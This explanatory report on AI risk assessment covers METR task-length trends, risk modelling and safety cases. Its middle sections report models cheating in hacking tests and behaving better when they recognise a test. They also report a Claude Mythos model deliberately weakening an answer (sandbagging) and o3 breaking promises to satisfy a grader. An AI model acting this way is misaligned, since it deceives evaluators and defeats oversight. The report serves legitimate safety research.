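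The models did worse on work that needs judgement. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. But it also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. So the best designs seem close to useful, and the improvement over one year is large. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had given Opus 5.5 a similar test of conceptual reasoning in September, along with a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget.

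Long tasks are harder to measure partly because someone has to do them first. A set of 20 tasks that each take an expert a month, with three experts attempting each one, would take five years of expert time. METR can estimate the times instead, but then the difficulty scale rests partly on guesswork. Open-ended tasks are also hard to score. No program can check whether a research idea was good, so people have to score the answers, and they may disagree or find out only much later who was right. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

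There is good reason to doubt that progress on checkable tasks fully carries over to other tasks. Developers train models through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well and works best where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI has reported that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths implied by benchmarks are 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times those Google found. These ratios probably overstate the error in METR's measurements, because Naam derived the benchmark figures by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons, and some of the gap may come from that conversion. Still, even a fraction of the gap would be a strong reason not to read a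 time horizon of several days as the ability to replace an employee for several days.

How reassuring this is depends on the threat model. Automating AI research probably requires good judgement about which experiments are worth running, so weak results on open-ended tasks are directly relevant. But an attacker looking for a software flaw can usually check immediately whether an attack works, so the fast trend on checkable tasks may be more relevant to cyberattacks.

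### Measuring how a model tends to behave

In a behaviour evaluation, the tester puts the model in a situation with a tempting wrong option and counts how often it takes that option. Ruling out rare misbehaviour takes many runs. If a model behaves well in all 300 runs of a test, its true rate of misbehaviour in that test could still be around 1%.

Evaluators now commonly measure cheating. The UK's AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside a task's permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI looked for cheating in its capability evaluations, without prompting any model to cheat. A second AI model read the full record of each run and flagged violations. Because this monitor can miss some, AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI ran 475 hacking tests on each of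 five frontier models and reported on 21 July that all five had tried to cheat.

Cheating also makes capability results harder to interpret. A model that gets the answer by breaking the rules has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure, so its score may be too high. But breaking the rules may itself require considerable skill, and an assessor who discards those runs would miss that skill.

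A tester who runs the same tasks on each new model can use cheating rates to tell whether a developer's latest model behaves better or worse than its last. These rates don't rank models by catastrophic risk, because most cheating on a task would harm nobody, and a model that never cheats could still help a user who asks for something terrible. The rates also can't be applied directly to ordinary use, since hacking tests cannot represent everything that agents do.

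A model's tendency to ignore limits to finish a test has some bearing on loss of control, because the model may also ignore them when it has access to a company's training systems. Even a low rate of violations there could add up over many tasks. Evaluators have reason to look harder at what a model does with real permissions if it often ignores limits in tests. A low rate is encouraging if the model didn't recognise that it was being tested.

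### When models recognise the test

Joe Needham and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then.

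Models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues tested a training method intended to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models broke rules less often when they believed they were being tested than when they believed they were not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the test, and these figures don't show how much.

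A model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is worse for capability tests, because a low score is reassuring only if the model tried. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in December 2025, describes an experiment in which one team trained models to hide abilities and another team tried to tell them apart from ordinary models. The second team could not do so reliably. Further training consistently brought out the hidden abilities, even with a single correct demonstration of the task, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Signs of sandbagging have also appeared in a model that was not deliberately trained to do it. Anthropic documented a case in which a Claude Mythos model submitted a deliberately weakened answer because a perfect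 one might look suspicious.

Reinforcement learning may also make behaviour tests less trustworthy. During training, a grader, usually an automated one, scores the model's output. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what people want, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader will score well. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell which of the two the model has learned by watching what it does.

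*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish models that seek reward from models that follow their developer. Researchers from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding task, which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A model that follows its developer should keep the promise when the leadership wants honesty, whatever the grader rewards.

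A version of o3 from late in its training did the opposite. It broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The tendency to follow the grader's supposed preference also rose, on average, across 14 coding evaluations on harmless matters of programming style, though its strength varied between them.

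These were intermediate versions of o3 from a run without safety training, so the figures do not describe the product that customers used. The invented documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, because the early version broke its promise much less often after either set than before. But comparing two copies of one model gives strong evidence of cause and effect, and neither caveat explains why the gap grew so much. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues examined an open model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. It shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

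A model like this would probably do very well on a behaviour evaluation, since an evaluation has a grader too. It could then behave badly in the situations that matter for catastrophic risk, where nobody is checking or the checks are poor.

Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the models because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may recognise a test. When they tried using instructions, GPT-5.5, for example, treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. Their method requires permission to retrain copies of the model, so an evaluator who can only send prompts cannot use it. METR used ordinary access through an interface for its capability tests of both Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5.

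## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

Even a perfect test of a model would measure only one of the factors that determine risk. An assessor also has to estimate how many people would attempt the harm and how often, how likely they would be to succeed with and without the model, how often safeguards would stop the model from helping them, and how much damage a successful attempt would do. Two assessors who accept the same test results could still produce risk estimates that differ about five-hundredfold if one expects an attempt every week and the other expects one every decade.

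Some developers acknowledge this about their own tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a small uplift trial as one input to its assessment of marginal biological risk, not as a measure of that risk. Someone still has to combine the inputs, either by calculating a number or by writing a structured argument.

### A worked example

Suppose ten groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, once each, and 1% of attempts succeed without AI. (All these figures are invented.) The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 a year, or one a decade. If a new model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected number rises to 0.30 a year.

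The developer then adds a safeguard that removes the model's help in 90% of attempts. Nine of the ten groups are back at a 1% chance of success and one still has a 3% chance, so the expected number of successes a year is 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12. The model now adds 0.02 successes a year, down from 0.20. If each success killed 1,000 people, the expected deaths would be 100 a year without the model, 300 with the model and 120 with the model and the safeguard. Most years would still have no deaths. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year would be about 10% without the model, 26% with the model and 11% with the model and the safeguard.

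The calculation assumes that the model changes only the success rate. If ten more groups also tried because the model existed, the figure with the safeguard would double to 0.24, even though the safeguard worked just as well. An uplift trial can't detect this effect, because researchers recruit the participants and tell them what to attempt.

### Probabilistic risk assessment, step by step

Nuclear engineers also had to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened. They used probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a rare event into steps that are common enough to study, then combines them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

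An assessor begins by choosing scenarios, each specifying who acts, against what target and by what means. The final figure will not include the risk from any scenario the assessor leaves out.

The next step is often an event tree, which starts with an initiating event and branches at each later step that could succeed or fail. In the invented example, the initiating event is an attempt. The group has a 25% chance of obtaining what it needs, a 20% chance of solving the technical problems and a 20% chance of avoiding discovery until the attack. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the chance that all three succeed is 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 1%. A model that raised the chance of solving the technical problems to 60% would bring the total to 3%, as above. Even raising it to 100% would bring the total to only 5%. Most capability tests bear on this technical step, and their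 scores contain no information about the other two.

A fault tree works backwards from the harm to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Where several causes are all necessary, the assessor multiplies their probabilities. Where any one is enough, the assessor adds their probabilities and subtracts the overlap. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting in by one route and an independent 20% chance by another, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.2 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 44%. The nuclear power and aviation industries use both kinds of tree together, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that AI developers apply similar principles.

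The assessor then works out the harm for each scenario and adds up the scenarios:

expected annual harm = sum of (attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success)

The last part of the result is its range of uncertainty, which for AI is usually the most important part. In the example, ten attempts a year, each with a 3% chance of success and 1,000 deaths if it succeeded, gave 300 expected deaths a year. Suppose the assessor knows each input only to within a factor of ten: 3 to 30 attempts, a success rate of 1% to 10%, and 300 to 3,000 deaths. Each of these uncertainties may look tolerable alone, but together they give a thousandfold range, from 9 expected deaths a year to 9,000.

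If the errors in the three inputs are unrelated, the inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Assessors account for this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. If each tenfold range covers 90% of the likely values, spread symmetrically around the middle on a logarithmic scale, the product's 90% range is about 54-fold, from roughly 40 deaths to 2,100. This narrowing depends entirely on the errors being unrelated. If an assessor who underestimates one input tends to underestimate them all, the range widens back towards a thousandfold.

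For AI, the inputs are probably related. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at evading detection too, yet most current risk models assume the inputs are independent. Accounting for these relationships takes a lot of work, because a risk model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Published ranges are therefore probably too narrow, even when they look very wide.

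### A ransomware estimate taken apart

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published one of the most detailed applications of the method to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general procedure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage.

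Each of the nine is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every uncertain quantity is a node and arrows run from each quantity to those that depend on it. AI performance on two hacking benchmarks is at the root. Cybench has 40 problems in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Arrows lead from benchmark performance to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage, so changing the benchmark result changes all of these estimates.

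In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt their systems and demand a ransom. The SaferAI team first estimated the risk without AI.

| Input, without AI | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom cost per success | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
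| Recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The attack can fail at any of nine steps, each with a chance of success between 50% and 90%. Multiplying these chances gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. The annual damage is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

The team reached its figure of ten groups by starting from an assumed 700 criminal affiliates (gangs and individuals who use ransomware that others develop). It assumed that about 200 of these were groups of the right size and that 40% of those groups attacked companies of the right size. Of the groups that did, it assumed that 40% used both theft and encryption, and that 29% of those using both broke in through a software flaw. It had three estimates for the number of attempts a group makes: 150 based on working capacity, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on how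 often a group would need a payout to stay motivated. It chose 200, leaning towards the first.

This estimate is informed guesswork, but it shows every guess. A reader who thinks that 60% of the groups attack companies of this size can use that figure instead and get 50% more groups. Readers can't adjust a report that calls the risk "moderate" in this way, because it gives them no figures to change.

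### Asking experts

No database records how much a given level of AI help improves a ransomware gang's chances, so the SaferAI team had to use expert elicitation, a structured way of turning experts' judgements into probabilities. The team followed the IDEA procedure, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate.

Experts estimated a gang's chance of completing one step of the attack with help from an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task, assuming the previous step had worked. They gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They first answered alone, then discussed their reasons in an online meeting run by experienced forecasters, and then answered again alone. The discussion lets people correct misunderstandings, and the private second round makes it easier to disagree with the most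 confident person in the meeting.

The work is slow, and the ransomware scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert over weeks or months. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

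An organiser can weight experts by their record. In the best-known method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, the experts also answer test questions to which the organiser knows the answers. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 such questions, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true answer. Someone who achieves this with narrow ranges gets a high weight, and someone whose ranges contain the true answer only nine times gets little or none. Suppose an expert with a weight of 0.8 puts an attack's chance of success at 3% and one with a weight of 0.2 puts it at 12%. The weighted average is 4.8%, compared with 7.5% if both count equally.

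SaferAI gave its nine experts equal weight, including the one who seems to have missed the baseline. Weighting them by their accuracy on test questions might have helped with such mistakes. It would have helped less with the hardest judgements, such as how much more damage an AI would cause, because no closely similar question has a known answer. The test questions would have to cover related topics, such as last year's ransomware payments, and people who know those figures well may be no better at foreseeing the effects of a new technology.

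The organiser also has to choose how to combine the answers. If half the experts say 1% and half say 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%. The geometric mean, which averages by multiplying rather than adding, is about 7%, so the choice of formula changes the estimate more than threefold. The SaferAI team avoided averaging at this stage. Each run of its simulation picked one expert at random and took all the inputs from that person. The final spread therefore includes the disagreement between experts, and the judgements of someone who was pessimistic about everything stay together.

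Human experts could cover only one of the nine scenarios, so the team used language models playing five kinds of security specialist for the other eight. On the shared scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates implied a far larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times larger. Jackson and colleagues also worry that the method is circular, because the risk is estimated by the same kind of system as the one being assessed. One cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated values for plausibility, but this gives little protection against errors that seem plausible.

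### What the SaferAI models found

With simulated experts and the best AI of late 2025, the ransomware estimate had a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, roughly a 200-fold spread. The most likely value, about $103 million, is not comparable with the $102 million estimated without AI, so their similarity doesn't show that AI made no difference. The earlier figure was calculated by multiplying best guesses, while the later one is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a long upper tail. For an AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks, the range was higher, from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

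AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. The team did not find that weak attackers generally gained more than strong ones, or that any one factor, such as the number of attempts, drove the increase across scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time would cause skilled attackers more trouble than it was worth. They may have been right, but part of the fall was an artefact of their often giving narrower ranges than the baseline. In a lopsided distribution, much of the average comes from the long upper tail, so cutting off the tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. A reader who saw only the headline figure could have mistaken this effect for a real fall in the risk from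 espionage.

The estimates also assume that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, with no working safeguards, and that defenders do not respond with AI of their own. Both assumptions raise the estimated damage. Murray and colleagues advise using the numbers for comparisons rather than basing decisions on their exact values, which seems right given a 200-fold range.

### A larger estimate from 2026

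In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) built on SaferAI's method to estimate how much harm the companies' differently worded thresholds would correspond to. They started with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then judged that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use it through a public interface.

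Anterola and colleagues compare this with the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, and they are confident that the added cost of public access would exceed it. This conclusion is more reliable than the $67.9 billion estimate, mainly because cybercrime is already so expensive. The extra $67.9 billion is about 14% of the baseline, and an increase of just 0.2% would be enough to exceed $1 billion, so the conclusion would hold even with large errors in the inputs.

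It is much less clear that the figure measures catastrophic risk. SB 53 refers to a single incident, while the figure is a total for a year, a mismatch that Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. About $49.65 billion of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, which cause damage through many small crimes. A million frauds of $1,000 each cost as much as one billion-dollar attack on a power grid, but only the attack is a catastrophe. An assessor of catastrophic risk needs to know the chance of a single very large loss, which can't be worked out from an expected total.

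All the inputs specific to AI are the team's own judgements, and the result is a single figure with no range. Even the best-measured input is imprecise. GPT-5.5 completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. The calculation also leaves out any benefit to defenders. If AI helped defenders enough to cancel 75% of the added phishing and malware damage, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

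The exercise may be most useful for showing how release conditions affect risk. Expected harm depends on who can access the model, so the same model could be unacceptable as a public product but acceptable inside one company. To keep expected harm below $1 billion, a developer's restrictions would have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5% of what they would have under public release. Nobody has shown that any existing set of restrictions achieves this. Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence on how well safeguards work as "severely limited", which affects every estimate of residual risk.

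Anterola and colleagues tried the same steps for biological weapons and found too little evidence to support a numerical estimate. They could identify the missing measurements, which is more honest than giving an unsupported number.

### Safety cases

The main alternative to a numerical risk estimate is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and industries from car-making to healthcare have since adopted it.

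A safety case has a claim at the top, an argument that breaks it into smaller claims, and evidence under each of those. For an imaginary chatbot, the top claim might be that offering it through a monitored service does not substantially raise the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. The smaller claims might be that the model gives novices little practical help, and that safeguards would stop nearly everyone who sought such help. Evidence for the first could include an uplift trial. Evidence for the second could include the results of hired attackers' attempts to get past the safeguards, and records confirming that the filters were running.

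A reviewer can challenge any part of this structure. For example, the trial's participants may have been less skilled than the likely attackers, or the filters may not cover every route into the model, as with Anthropic's contractors. METR's review of Anthropic's February argument about automated research worked this way.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims, arguments and evidence in safety cases into types. For example, some claims hold only under stated constraints, such as a limited group of users, and some arguments infer safety by comparing one system with another. Comparative arguments are often the easiest to support, but they have the same weakness as marginal risk figures.

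The format also makes it easy to overlook how doubts accumulate, so a reader who accepts each step can end up far more confident in the conclusion than the steps justify. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true and a reviewer is 95% confident in each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

### Should assessors put a number on it?

Murray and colleagues argue for numerical estimates partly because they can be proved wrong. Almost no outcome would disprove a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, but a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage is wrong if damage doesn't rise. Numbers also make it possible to assess whether a safeguard is enough. A capability threshold may require stronger protection even when no one has estimated how much that protection would reduce the risk.

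The most common objection is that these estimates are falsely precise. Nobody knows how many groups will attempt a biological attack next year, even if the estimate assumes 10. Worse, people can choose inputs that give the answer they want. In the thousandfold example, a company eager to release its model could defend inputs that give an estimate of 9 deaths a year, and a critic could defend inputs that give 9,000.

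Supporters reply that a verbal rating hides the same guesses, and that a company that can choose its inputs can just as easily choose the word "low". This is a good reply if the developer publishes the inputs and the full range, so that outsiders can change the inputs they disagree with. It fails if the public sees only a single figure, which would look more scientific than a word but be just as hard to check. Another option is a coarser scale. Jackson and colleagues describe the framework in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) as one in which assessors document their assumptions and place each risk in a band, without attempting an exact probability.

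Missing scenarios are a more serious problem. A risk model adds up only the paths that someone thought to include, so Jackson and colleagues say that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptably low. Safety cases can omit hazards too, but a good one has to claim explicitly that it covers all the important hazards, which reviewers can then dispute.

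How much the guesswork matters depends on the decision. In the worked example, the safeguard removes 90% of the harm the AI model adds, whether there are ten groups or a thousand and whether an attack kills a hundred people or a million. A risk model can therefore help a developer choose between two safeguards even if its totals are nearly worthless, because the least certain inputs cancel out. They do not cancel out when the developer is deciding whether the remaining risk is small enough to release the AI model.

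For a release decision, a safety case that includes a risk model seems better than either alone. The risk model can support a claim such as "we have identified and estimated the main routes to harm", but the safety case must also give reasons to trust the model's estimates. Jackson's and Murray's groups both regard the two methods as complementary.

### When the model changes

In a Bayesian network, an assessor can enter a new test result and recalculate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to monitor how close a risk is to an intolerable level. The underlying rule, Bayes' theorem, says how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief:

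P(dangerous | result) = P(result | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(result)

Suppose an assessor thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. (These figures are again invented.) A dangerous model would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and a harmless model would pass it 30% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. If it fails, the probability drops to about 3%.

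Now suppose that a dangerous model might recognise the test and fail on purpose, so that it would pass only half the time. A failure then leaves the probability at 15%, about four times as high. Evaluation awareness therefore makes a low score weaker evidence of safety, and an assessor who ignores it will lower the risk estimate too much after every low score.

Updating also depends on tests where scores can still rise. When the SaferAI team ran its simulations in October 2025, the best AI it considered solved 55% of Cybench. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93% and rejected the benchmark as saturated. Scores on BountyBench could still rise considerably, but the parts of the network that depend on Cybench can hardly register further progress. Someone would have to choose a harder benchmark and ask the experts new questions.

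The baseline also gets harder to estimate. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without advanced AI to become increasingly scarce as criminals adopt it. Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other, so a network based on last year's typical attack may omit a step that has since become important.

To update a safety case, the assessor has to find every claim that a change affects and check whether its evidence still holds. Entering a new score isn't enough. If a new model can give novices substantial help, the claim that it can't is false, and the conclusion rests entirely on the safeguards. Evidence that was adequate when the safeguards were a second line of defence may then be too weak. Anthropic was close to this position with Claude Opus 4. A claim can also fail even if the model stays the same, for example when customers connect it to a new tool or a filter stops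 running.

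## Checking estimates of harms that have never happened

Analysts can roughly check an estimate of ransomware damage against what companies lose the following year, but they have no cases against which to check an estimate of the chance that AI will help someone start a pandemic. Waiting for a few would mean failing to prevent the harm the estimate is meant to help avoid.

### What a quiet record proves

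AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose catastrophes occur at random, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Statisticians usually treat a rate as excluded if it would have left less than a 5% chance of the quiet record. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so:

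95% upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 / T

Three years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about one a year. If catastrophes happened once every two years on average, there would still be a 22% chance of seeing none in three years. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

Drug researchers use the same formula, with patients in place of years, and call it the rule of three. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. For any such result, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. AI assessors cannot enlarge their sample as drug researchers can by recruiting more patients, because they have only one world to observe.

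Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help much. A billion conversations without a catastrophe would put the upper limit on the rate of catastrophe at three per billion, which still allows for three catastrophes in the next billion conversations.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, which is hard to defend when models keep getting more capable and more people use them. If the rate doubles every year, the expected number of catastrophes in the coming year equals the total for the entire past, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. A record without a catastrophe, however long, then couldn't rule out an average of three in the coming year. Better safeguards could instead lower the rate, and the past would then overstate the danger. The record alone can't show whether the rate is rising or falling.

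### The limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and industrial plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much failure-free testing would show that a program met a standard as strict as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They concluded that, for an observer with no other information, a program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again before it fails. Establishing an even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

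Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait for a failure would be over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. These figures assume a constant failure rate, and Butler and Finelli note that a changing rate would require even more testing.

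Other evidence can add to testing, but it is usually weaker than it looks. For example, a developer might point out that its methods have always produced safe models. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, the eleventh would still have about an 8% chance of being unsafe. This estimate holds only if the eleventh model resembles the first ten, and developers release new models largely because they can do things the old ones couldn't.

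Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards can underestimate the chance that they all fail, because safeguards often fail on the same cases. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts, they fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, perhaps because some inputs were hard for all the programmers to handle.

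Testing may not reveal such a link either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and the testers could conclude that the system was a thousand times safer than it was. An AI developer that relies on a model's training, an input filter and a monitor has the same problem, especially if it built all three from similar models.

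### When the reasoning may be wrong

If testing can't establish a very low probability, the claim has to rest on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows. A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a million has really estimated that chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is:

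P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A), the figure in the report, is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it isn't.

Suppose the report's figure is 10⁻⁶, the argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, and the catastrophe would have a 1% chance of happening in that case:

P(X) = (0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

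The result is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the report's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If a refined calculation lowered the report's figure to 10⁻⁹, the total would fall by only 1%, whereas halving the chance that the argument is unsound would reduce the total by almost half.

The chance that an argument about AI risk contains a serious mistake is probably higher than 1%. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that, with closer scrutiny, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong, even though a mistake can kill someone. Nuclear physics is much more settled than the science behind arguments about AI risk, yet the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction that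 turned out to supply most of the energy.

In the best-known case, some people feared that collisions in particle accelerators might create a black hole or a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Even if the collider is perfectly safe, no human argument is nearly reliable enough to support that number.

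### Objections to the argument

A mistake could just as easily make most estimates too high as too low, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion and could be too low by far more. The effect also shrinks as the estimate grows. If an assessor already puts a risk at 10%, an extra 0.01% hardly matters. For AI, the formula therefore matters mainly for claims that a risk is negligible.

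Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) addresses the related worry that anyone could block any project by claiming a tiny chance of a vast disaster. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny.

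Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could also be wrong. But in one of their examples, their method raises an estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. Someone who thought the method had a 90% chance of being wrong should still estimate about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the original figure.

The harder problem is that nobody knows what value to give P(X|not A). The total of 10⁻⁴ above came from setting it at 1%, but setting it at one in a million would have left the total at one in a million. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, as one of Ord and colleagues' examples shows. An accelerator in New York had run for five years on a safety argument that put the risk below two in a billion a year but had a gap in it. The two researchers who found the gap redid the analysis and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. Similarly, METR found the argument in Anthropic's February report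 inadequate but thought the risk might still be very low.

So the formula is a poor way to produce a number, but it is useful for deciding where to do more work. Adding a second, independent argument helps much more than refining the first. If each argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 0.01%, and the total in the worked example falls from 10⁻⁴ to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments in this way. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unable to shed their electric charge as the dangerous scenario required, and that even if both claims were wrong, the long lives of certain stars showed that such black holes were harmless.

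Independent arguments are harder to find for AI. A developer might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability and that, even with it, the model wouldn't misuse it. A model that can tell when it is being tested could undermine the evidence for both claims.

### What happened to nuclear power's estimates

Nuclear power is a rare case in which experts calculated the probability of an unprecedented disaster and then had decades to see what happened. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recounts how the calculation came about. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, so they paid for a three-year study led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, and Saul Levine of the commission's own staff.

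The results, published in October 1975, were very reassuring. According to the press release, a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of being killed by a reactor accident, and nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than non-nuclear human activities.

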